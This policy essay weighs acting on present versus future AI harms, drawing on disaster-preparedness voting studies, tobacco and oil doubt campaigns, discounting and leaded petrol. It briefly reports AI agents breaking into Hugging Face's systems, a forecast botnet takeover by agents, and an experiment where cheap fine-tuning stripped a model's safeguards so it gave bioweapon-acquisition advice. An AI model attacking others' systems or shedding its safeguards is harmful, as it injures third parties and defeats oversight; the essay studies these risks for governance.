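### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had shown what a badly behaved group could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

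Amodei wanted every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask for a halt, but he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

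He also said he had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a substantial concession to people who prefer to wait, because it means acting can be too early as well as too late. In the calculation, e was low in 2023 and has risen since.

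The Hugging Face incident supports Amodei's claim about how agents can behave, but the botnet he describes is a forecast. He has seen more of the newest models than most of his critics have. He also runs a company that has taken the first formal step towards a possible public share sale, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A slower race could suit a company that is already near the front. Outside evaluators could help the public judge his claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that they had started work at Anthropic, and he proposed laws that would require evaluators, risk assessments and audits, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. The FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, had a provision for mandatory independent verification, which OpenAI supported, according to Singh (2026) in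 *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*.

### When early rules are wrong

A rule written before a harm appears may cover the wrong things. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, warns that the definitions in many state and federal AI bills may not fit future models. Some proposals apply only to models built with more than a certain amount of computing power, which Casper and colleagues accept can be a poor measure of danger. A mistaken rule can also stay in force until courts or later governments undo it, as happened with American restrictions on encryption.

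Early rules may also do far more harm than their supporters expect. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. If c is 10 instead of 1 in the original example and p is still 10%, waiting is the better choice once f exceeds 10%, instead of 91%. Amodei replies that progress would still seem fast under his plan, but we still wouldn't know how many patients would die in the extra year or two.

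Casper and colleagues answer the objection mainly for process rules. If a government sets the registration threshold badly, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms, which is a small burden compared with the risks. Leading developers have also publicly promised to take several of the listed measures, including risk assessments. Some companies fear that the reports will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from such information.

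That reply is somewhat too simple, because legislators also respond to panic and lobbying. The line between process and substance is also not always clear. For example, a rule that a developer must pass an outside assessment before releasing a model effectively bans models that fail.

Legislators can limit the damage from a bad rule by giving it an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone makes the case for it again. This works only if evidence can count against the rule. Amodei, quoted in Lawfare, has said that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be capable of finding a lack of it. An expiry date would not help patients who died waiting for treatments that a slowdown delayed, so a long slowdown needs a much stronger case about p and f than a duty to report incidents does.

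## The case for governing both kinds of harm with the same rules

A duty to report serious AI incidents would cover both a hiring program that marked down women and an agent that broke into another company's computers. People who care mainly about one of these problems could still vote for the duty. Some writers conclude from cases like this that governments rarely have to choose between present and future harms.

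People who favor governing both kinds of harm with the same rules may mean that the harms have common causes, that the same measures reduce both, or that people who disagree about which harms matter most can still support the same law. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the Keystone plant's fine particles and carbon dioxide came from the same coal, but the plant's scrubbers did not reduce the carbon dioxide.

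### Common causes

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that researchers were wrong to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They thought people worried about the long term should follow today's problems, because the policies and collaborations that form around them could affect what happens much later. People working on today's problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

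These are good reasons for each group to read the other's work, but they don't show that the harms have a common cause. A better example of a common cause is that nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives the answers it does. A parole board therefore can't rule out that its software uses a stand-in for race, and a developer can't be sure what goals a much more capable system would pursue. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI ethics researchers call their work on this problem "transparency" and AI safety researchers call theirs "interpretability". A method that worked would probably help both.

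A present harm can also help cause a future one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent machine does this abruptly. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken economies and governments until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. In one part of it, criminals break into internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, at first to steal people's identities. Later they link the hijacked devices into AI-run botnets that launch increasingly sophisticated attacks on power grids. Meanwhile, fabricated videos and targeted propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Markets collapse, people riot,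 and the distrust that the propaganda created makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The early steps are easy to believe, because criminals already hijack devices and spread propaganda. The last step, from a terrible crisis to a permanent collapse, is the hardest to believe. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. But the world recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread than that the damage would last.

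A long sequence of events can also be unlikely even when every step is plausible. If six steps each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen less than 2% of the time. But many different sequences could lead to the same outcome, which raises the total risk. Kasirzadeh assigns no probabilities in her own example, and she wants researchers to study these interactions with computer simulations.

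She proposes different rules for the two kinds of catastrophe. To prevent a decisive one, she recommends central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. To prevent an accumulative one, she wants many separate bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. So even if present harms contribute to future ones, a government might need two kinds of oversight that exchange information.

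*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay from Cambridge, describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are obvious. The essay suggests concentrating on effects 5 to 15 years away, which may be near enough to predict but still possible to change.

### Rules that begin when a model is designed

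*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) makes the more practical claim that the same regulation would reduce both kinds of harm. The three law professors want governments to oversee AI while it is being designed and trained, as well as after people start using it. Their longer article, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024), proposes that developers might need a licence for each new system. Depending on the system, applicants would have to show that it was safe, accurate and free of discrimination.

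Arbel and colleagues begin the article with an experiment that helps explain why they want to intervene so early. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a model made by Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues accept that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But anyone who has downloaded a model can run it at home, where a regulator who only polices uses is unlikely to notice.

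Tokson and colleagues also expect early laws to make later ones easier to pass. Once a statute on AI exists, legislators can amend it to cover a new danger instead of starting again, though they can also amend it to make it weaker.

A carmaker that must pay for the crashes its self-driving cars cause has a reason to test them thoroughly, and Tokson and colleagues hope this would encourage more careful testing of AI in general. Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue it.

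They illustrate their claim with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a developer plans to sell a general-purpose model that employers will use to sort job applications. Testers could look for a present harm by submitting pairs of applications identical except for the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. This test could have caught the bias in Amazon's hiring algorithm, which marked down women because the company had mostly hired men in the past. The testers could look for a future harm by asking the model for dangerous biological information, trying to talk it out of its instructions, and watching what it does in unfamiliar situations.

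Tests for present harms and tests for future harms both require access to the model before its release, skilled testers, and someone with the power to delay the release if the results are bad. A government that had arranged all this for one set of tests could add the other fairly cheaply.

The tests would be quite different. Testers looking for discrimination need hundreds of pairs of applications, because they are measuring a difference between averages, and somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. If testers get the model to give instructions for making a virus, one success may be enough to fail it. An employer may also introduce a bias after the sale by training the model on its own records, so somebody would have to test for discrimination again. Testing can also cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

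A licence that a developer must get before building anything is much harder to justify than a test. Arbel and colleagues defend it with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst possible result is the least bad. In the waiting calculation, the worst case is that the harm occurs. The government then pays c whether it acted early or late, and the remaining damage is H(1 − e) if it acted early or H(1 − f) if it waited. Under maximin, it should therefore act now whenever e is greater than f, however small p is.

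This removes the need to estimate p, but a government would then give up very large benefits to avoid a very unlikely disaster. Arbel and colleagues accept that trade. Narayanan and Kapoor would not, so they could support the tests for discrimination and still reject the licence.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Laws often pass with the votes of people who want them for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such a decision an incompletely theorized agreement, because the people who make it leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example and recommend the same approach for AI. They think it suits urgent practical problems when nobody expects to settle the underlying dispute soon.

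One of their examples is regulation of systems that secretly influence what people believe. Someone worried about present harms might support it because companies already collect personal data and use it to steer behaviour, while someone worried about the distant future might support it because a government could one day use such systems to impose its values permanently. The two could agree on the text of a bill without either persuading the other.

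Counting only one kind of harm will miss some worthwhile measures. Suppose a rule costs 1, prevents present harm worth 0.6, and reduces expected future harm by another 0.6. It is worth adopting because its total benefit is 1.2. But anyone who counts only present harms, or only future ones, would vote against it. To pass it, a government needs legislators who care about both.

Stix and Maas use three episodes from the history of technology to argue that experts have more influence when they work together:

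- In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed closely on what they wanted and built links with Soviet colleagues. They helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.
- In 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, biologists and lawyers set shared standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms.
- In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a crude picture of nanotechnology, and Stix and Maas think the field lost a chance to interest politicians in developing it responsibly.

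Three chosen cases can't show that unity caused the successes, since experts may find it easier to unite when a problem is easier to solve. The cases also provide little evidence on whether people focused on present harms can work with people focused on future ones. The biologists at Asilomar, for instance, were mostly worried about accidents that had not yet happened.

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) suggested a different division of the field, between people who care about AI's effects on society, whether soon or later, and those who build it out of intellectual interest. That might produce a larger coalition, but its members would still have to agree on particular laws.

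Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement of this kind may break down as AI changes, because its members have never worked out how far they agree. The members may also settle on one policy too early, when a longer argument would have led them all to prefer another. Stix and Maas seem most worried that a coalition might agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which would hide its disagreements without changing what any developer does. They therefore want agreements to specify concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

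### Limited time and money

Critics of this approach point out that a legislature can consider only so many bills, and a regulator can hire only so many people. American states have still worked on several AI problems at once. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and AI systems that escape control. But these totals combine many legislatures, and about seven in eight of the bills failed, so we can't tell from them whether a bill on one subject took time from a bill on another.

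Arbel and colleagues think that concern about one kind of harm tends to increase concern about the other. They cite a study in which Americans who had experienced the effects of climate change were more likely to report having changed their minds about it. This suggests that present damage can draw attention to future damage, but it is not evidence that worrying about future damage draws attention to present damage. Only evidence about how legislators and funders behave can settle whether the two causes compete.

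### A rule that fits neither harm

A shared rule must also define which systems it covers, and the two kinds of harm call for different definitions. A licence required only for models trained with a great deal of computing power will miss a small bank's loan-scoring program, while one required for every AI system will also cover harmless software that turns scanned forms into text. Legislators could write separate conditions for large models and for sensitive uses, but then they would have something close to two laws.

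The field of AI safety shows that giving two problems a common name doesn't guarantee attention to either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 2,182 papers in the field and finds that 28 of them, or 1.3%, deal with catastrophic risk, while none names Black communities, which biased systems in hiring and health care have harmed. Much of the research is about attacks on models and faults in their output. Some of it may help with both problems, since a better defence against attacks could protect people whom the research never mentions. Even so, a regulator could easily do what the field has done and measure whatever is easiest to measure in a model. A government could test whether a shared rule reduces both harms by trying it on a few developers and counting the problems it catches.

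### When supporters have to choose

Suppose a bill requires developers to test for discrimination and for dangerous biological knowledge, but it can pass only if its sponsors drop one test. Its supporters never agreed on why they wanted the bill, so they have no agreed way to decide which one to drop. They may face a similar problem when a measure reduces one harm and increases the other.

An agency set up by such a law would face the same choice every year when it divided its budget. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if people took "AI safety" to mean only the prevention of future catastrophes, projects on present harms could automatically get lower priority, and officials could stop consulting the experts who understood those harms. The sponsors could reduce this danger by writing both purposes into the law and giving each its own budget, though a later legislature could change that.

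The sponsors could use evidence to estimate how many unfair rejections one test would prevent and perhaps, very roughly, how much the other would reduce the chance of an epidemic. But they would need more than evidence to decide how to weigh an injustice certain to affect people alive now against a small chance of a much larger loss.

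## Why governments usually act on immediate harms first

Few legislators deliberately weigh a present injustice against a possible catastrophe. They respond to voters, the news, lobbyists and whatever evidence reaches them, and each of these usually favours acting on harms that people can already see. Economists reinforce this preference by giving distant losses less weight than near ones. But governments can also be slow to act on immediate harms. Leaded petrol was poisoning people within a few years of going on sale, and most rich countries took half a century or more to get rid of it.

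### What voters reward

The best-known evidence about voters comes from American spending on natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending in each county over the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself in other elections and allowed for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican doesn't distort the result.

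Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but they found no detectable gain from spending on preparedness. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

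Yet preparedness appears to have been a very good investment. When the government spent 1% more on it over two four-year election cycles, damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105%. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, and 0.105% of the average damage of $47 billion was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. To count later cycles, Healy and Malhotra assumed that flood defences and similar measures lose 6% of their value a year and that the money could have earned 4% elsewhere. On those assumptions, each dollar saved about $15 in total.

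The $15 figure is uncertain. Given the margin of error on the 0.105%, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average over projects that officials probably chose because they were urgent, so the next project might save less. *Ancestry diversity and investment in hazard mitigation* (2021) collects other estimates, which range from 1 cent to $7 per dollar. The lowest is for a $10 billion levee that New Orleans residents valued at $118 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the saving at $13, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

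Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters reward only recent spending. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, and preparedness spending won none even when one administration started and finished the project. Who received the money mattered more than when it was spent. Payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not.

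Voters may simply not hear about preparedness. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) and found that 69% put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% put relief first. They also asked about imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

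Their respondents were not a random sample, and they gave up nothing by supporting a hypothetical governor. But real voters approved 82% of the disaster preparedness referendums that state legislatures put to them between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% on all subjects. Some of those votes followed a recent disaster, which probably increased support.

Both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties had to find out for themselves, and news outlets don't report floods that never happened. Legislators also tend to think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicize a new levee.

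Voters sometimes reward protection they can see. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, studied a programme that helped households in Mexico City withstand water shortages. Neighbourhoods that received it gave more support to the party responsible than similar neighbourhoods that did not. But *Money Isn't Everything*, a study of Brazil, argues that voters are unlikely to reward relief where they can't tell who is responsible for dealing with disasters.

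### How a disaster changes the agenda

A government can know about a problem for years without acting on it. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this by describing three things that develop more or less separately: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and who holds office. A law becomes likely when all three come together, usually briefly, and somebody has a bill ready.

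In *After Disaster*, Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden calamity that makes both citizens and officials pay more attention to a public problem. His cases are earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also prompt interest groups to mobilise, either to widen the issue or to contain it. After an oil spill, for example, campaigners might blame the way the whole industry ships oil, while the company blames one captain.

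Policy can stay the same for a long time between such events. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the work of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who call one cause a "policy monopoly", in which a settled group controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Such a group can ignore a slowly growing harm more easily than a front-page disaster.

Focusing events, such as disasters, favour immediate harms because they happen on a particular day. The London smog of 1952 drew attention to coal smoke in a way that no single day's carbon dioxide emissions could. But a disaster can also prompt action against a future disaster elsewhere. In January 2005 experts called the levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", and little happened. That August, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra report that Californians approved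 $4.1 billion for flood control the next year, with 64% of the vote. In Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not directly protect, 67% voted for it. The discovery of the ozone hole also prompted action against future harm, although no disaster had occurred.

Attention then fades, often before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government planned to complete better defences for New Orleans by 1978, but they were still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of its voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions in the two surveys differed slightly, which exaggerates the fall, but probably not by much.

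Most disasters don't have even this temporary effect. In the counties Healy and Malhotra studied, heavier damage led to more relief but not to measurably more preparedness. The break-in at Hugging Face is more like what Katrina was for California than what it was for New Orleans, since it did limited damage and people such as Amodei cite it as a sign of something worse.

### Costs now and benefits later

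Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. It would save $2 billion at a cost of $1 billion, so a government ought to adopt it. But each company has good reason to spend millions opposing it, and hardly anyone would write a letter to save $20. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965, and it is stronger when the benefit comes later. If the $20 arrives in 40 years, many of the people who will receive it are now children or not yet born.

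Companies also face immediate costs when a government tackles a present harm, so their opposition alone doesn't explain why governments take longer to act on future harms. The difference is that people whom a technology has already hurt can push for action. They can form a group, sue, and testify to a legislature, and sympathetic reporters can interview them.

Governments nonetheless do sometimes impose costs now for the sake of later benefits. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, asks when elected governments do this, and identifies three obstacles:

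- Voters pay little attention to policy, so they may notice the cost and never hear about the benefit.
- Long-term effects are complicated, so politicians can't be confident that the benefit will arrive.
- Interest groups would rather gain at one another's expense than accept a cost now in return for a larger benefit later.

Jacobs tested his argument on pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. As Jonathan Boston, a scholar of public policy, summarises the argument, a government is more likely to invest if it is safe from defeat at the next election, expects a high long-term return and has institutions that can carry the policy through.

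A pension scheme that is running short of money shows why the third obstacle matters. Unions may want employers to pay more, and employers may want the government to cut pensions. Either side can become better off without making the scheme richer. In the late 1990s, Canada's federal government and most of its provinces instead agreed to raise contributions from both workers and employers in steps, from less than 6% of covered pay to 9.9% by 2003. They also agreed to invest the surplus, and the fund grew.

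Pensions are easier for governments to plan for than most future harms, because an actuary can estimate fairly well how much a scheme will owe in 2050 and many of the people who pay in will eventually collect. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for an AI catastrophe.

### Campaigns of doubt

A company can often delay regulation for years without having to prove that its product is safe. It can do this by keeping the question of safety unsettled, because officials who are waiting for scientists to agree won't act until they do.

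American cigarette makers adopted this strategy after research in the early 1950s linked smoking to cancer. In January 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research and stressing that scientists disagreed about the cause of lung cancer. Over the following decades they paid for a great deal of research, much of it on other possible causes of disease. In 1969 someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in an internal memo.

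Fossil-fuel companies later used much the same approach against limits on carbon dioxide. In the late 1970s and 1980s Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately, but for years afterwards the company publicly emphasised uncertainty in the science. In 1998 a group brought together by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a publicity plan that defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

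Smoking was already causing harm, yet the strategy worked for years. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke, most smokers never get it, and some people who have never smoked do. A statistician could show that cigarettes caused a large share of cases, but a doctor could not prove that they had caused a particular patient's tumour. Henneman and colleagues face the same difficulty with deaths from coal plants.

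Nobody knows how much sooner governments would have acted without these campaigns, because governments had other reasons to delay. Millions of voters smoked, tobacco taxes brought in revenue, and most of the world's economy ran on fossil fuels. People who delay action are also not always cynical. Howard (2011), reviewing Benjamin Ross and Steven Amter's book *The Polluters*, notes that polluters used such tactics well before the modern chemical industry did. But much of the book concerns scientists and engineers who often meant well and thought they knew best how to manage pollution.

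### Discounting

Economists usually count a future loss for less than the same loss today, partly because money invested now can grow and partly because they expect people in the future to be richer. If a harm of size H will occur in t years and the discount rate is r, then

value today = H / (1 + r)^t

For a harm of $1 trillion, this gives:

| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 100 years |
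|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $870 billion | $249 billion |
| 3% | $744 billion | $52 billion |
| 5.5% | $585 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 7% | $508 billion | $1.2 billion |

Using a discount rate of 7% instead of 3% reduces the present value of a harm ten years away by about a third, and divides the present value of a harm a century away by 45. In 2003 the White House told American agencies to report costs and benefits at both rates. The choice of rate matters much more for a rule about the climate in 2100 than for one about next year's smog, where it makes little difference.

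The 1.4% and 5.5% come from a dispute between two economists, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern used about 1.4% in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, while Nordhaus preferred about 5.5%. Both calculated the discount rate, r, as δ + ηg. Here δ is how much less people's welfare counts for each year further in the future they live, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern thought it wrong to value people less because they are born later, so he set δ at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance that humanity would die out. With η at 1 and g at 1.3%, that gives 1.4%. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and g at 2%, which gives 5.5%, because he thought the rate should match what investments earn. Otherwise, he argued, a government might spend money on the climate that would have helped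 future people more if it had been invested elsewhere. Stern's rate supported deep cuts in emissions straight away, and Nordhaus's supported a carbon tax that started low and rose. Data on investment returns can test part of Nordhaus's case, but they can't show how much the welfare of a person born in 2100 should count.

Discounting can reverse the decision about whether to wait. Take the earlier example of a harm that costs 100 times as much as the precaution and has a 10% chance of appearing, and suppose it would appear in 100 years. At a 3% discount rate, the government should wait even if it could prevent none of the harm later, because the expected loss is worth only about half the cost of the precaution today. At Stern's 1.4%, it should act now unless it could prevent more than 61% of the harm later. If the harm would appear in ten years, the threshold at 3% is 88%, close to the 91%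 without discounting.

A government could therefore use an ordinary discount rate to justify ignoring damage a century away, but not a danger it expects within a few years, such as Amodei's botnet. Discounting doesn't explain the neglect of disaster preparedness either. If Healy and Malhotra had used a discount rate of 7% instead of 4%, their $15 estimate would have fallen only to about $11.

### Leaded petrol

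In the early 1920s General Motors and its partners began to promote tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that improved engine performance. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The deaths caused a public scandal, and the federal government held a hearing about the additive on 20 May 1925.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had already warned of a much wider danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts a speech that April in which he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He also thought that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise poisoning from inhaled lead, because it spreads more widely through the body than swallowed lead and produces different symptoms.

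The government dealt with the harm that already had victims. A federal committee recommended rules for making and handling the additive, but in 1926 it found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. Drivers and their neighbours went on inhaling the lead, and for decades hardly anyone could measure the effect. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, researchers could not widely measure small enough quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. By then almost all the petrol in the world contained lead.

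In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on lead in petrol. It read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. Even then, the official who wrote the proposal had difficulty finding scientists who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The powerful car industry helped the cause because it needed unleaded petrol. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins these converters.

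Most high-income countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s, but 117 countries were still using it in 2002, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a statement by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP and its partners then ran a campaign that paid for technical help and refinery upgrades. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's speech. UNEP cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

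*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the medical evidence, calls the episode an object lesson in the danger of ignoring early warnings. But people remember Henderson partly because he was right, and far fewer remember the scientists whose warnings proved wrong. His prediction about politics was more useful. He saw that a harm could be happening everywhere and still go unnoticed.

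### What predicts action better than timing

Governments usually act on immediate harms first because these harms more often have other features that prompt action. People can see the damage and trace it to a cause, somebody has organised the victims, and an official can claim credit for the remedy. Governments are also more likely to act if the remedy is cheap for the companies that must adopt it, or profitable for other, equally powerful companies.

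Leaded petrol did immediate harm but lacked nearly all of these features until the 1970s. Everyone could see the victims of cigarettes, but it was hard to prove what had made a particular person ill, and a rich industry profited from the uncertainty. By contrast, airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 guarded against future attacks, but everyone had seen what such an attack could do, and every passenger could see the new checks. The American government spent heavily on it, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that it may have spent too much because voters rewarded the most visible precautions instead of the most useful ones.

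These cases are a weak test, because anyone who chooses them already knows how they ended. A better test would take a large sample of known harms, score each for these features before looking at the outcome, and then compare how long governments took to act.

Present harms from AI already differ in these ways. A woman who finds her face in a fabricated intimate image can show the harm to a legislator. An applicant whom a bank's program has unfairly turned down may never learn that the program was unfair, and the bank has little reason to tell her. The agents' attack on Hugging Face did much less damage than years of unfair refusals might do, but people knew when it happened, who was harmed and, before long, which company to blame.

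## Smog and carbon dioxide under one law

Tokson and colleagues expect that legislators who pass a law on AI can later extend it to new dangers. Something similar happened with air pollution law in the United States. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 mainly because smog was making people ill. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Act also covered carbon dioxide, though Congress had never ordered anyone to limit the gas. In February 2026 the EPA, which enforces the Act, decided that it could not use its powers over cars to address global warming after all, and that decision is now in court.

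### Donora and London

In late October 1948, a layer of warm air settled over Donora, a Pennsylvania mill town of about 14,000 people, and trapped the fumes from its zinc works and steel mill near the ground. Within days 20 people had died and about 6,000 had fallen ill. Rain cleared the air on 31 October, a few hours after the company shut down the zinc works.

Similar weather held coal smoke over London from 5 to 9 December 1952. Officials first put the toll at about 4,000 by counting how many more people than usual had died during the smog and shortly afterwards. Death rates stayed high until the end of February, and the government blamed influenza for the later deaths. In 2001 Michelle Bell and Devra Davis reexamined the records, concluded that influenza could explain only a small part of those deaths, and estimated that the smog had killed about 12,000 people. Their estimate depends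 on how bad the influenza was that winter. If it is roughly right, officials missed two thirds of the deaths from one of the most visible pollution disasters of the century.

Britain's Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956 that let local councils ban smoky fuels. American legislators moved more slowly. Congress began funding research in 1955, but the states remained largely responsible for controlling air pollution through most of the 1960s.

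### The 1965 report

By then government scientists were writing about smog and carbon dioxide together. The President's Science Advisory Committee, the main source of scientific advice to the White House, published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* in November 1965. The panel that wrote it included Charles David Keeling, who had measured carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii since 1958.

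The panel explained that burning coal, oil and gas released some gases that formed smog and others, like carbon dioxide, that were accumulating and might eventually change the climate. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2023) quotes the panel's projection that by 2000 the air would hold about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1965. The panel said marked changes in climate could follow, "not controllable through local or even national efforts".

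The projection of a 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 was too high. The concentration rose from about 320 parts per million in 1965 to about 370 in 2000, or roughly 15%, and the increase did not reach 25% until about 2015. The forecast was still useful despite being 15 years early, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

The panel was less sure about the warming itself. More than 40% of the carbon dioxide added by fossil fuels had entered the air between 1940 and 1960, when the world seemed to be cooling. The panel suspected that other influences, including dust and soot that block sunlight, had hidden the warming, and later research largely supported this. The panel asked for better measurements and more research, and raised the possibility of spreading reflective particles over the oceans to cool the planet.

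Three days after the report appeared, Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, described its carbon dioxide projection to the institute's annual meeting and told members that "time is running out".

### What Congress knew in 1970

In September 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, the Clean Air Act's principal sponsor, introduced the bill on the Senate floor. He warned that unchecked air pollution would continue to "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes". The Senate passed the bill 73 to 0, and President Nixon signed it on 31 December.

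Oreskes and colleagues searched archives to find out what Muskie's warning was based on. Two people had separately sent him a 1965 article from *Science* that discussed carbon dioxide and climate, and he wrote to one of its authors that he had read it. His staff kept a 1968 newsletter in which the Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, complained that people were releasing carbon dioxide faster than plants and oceans could absorb it. In 1963 the foundation had published a report that described the effects as "significant not to us but to the generations to follow". Russell Train, who ran the foundation for much of the 1960s, became the first chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality. In 1970 he told a Senate subcommittee that carbon dioxide and particles could have dramatic, long-term effects on the world's temperature.

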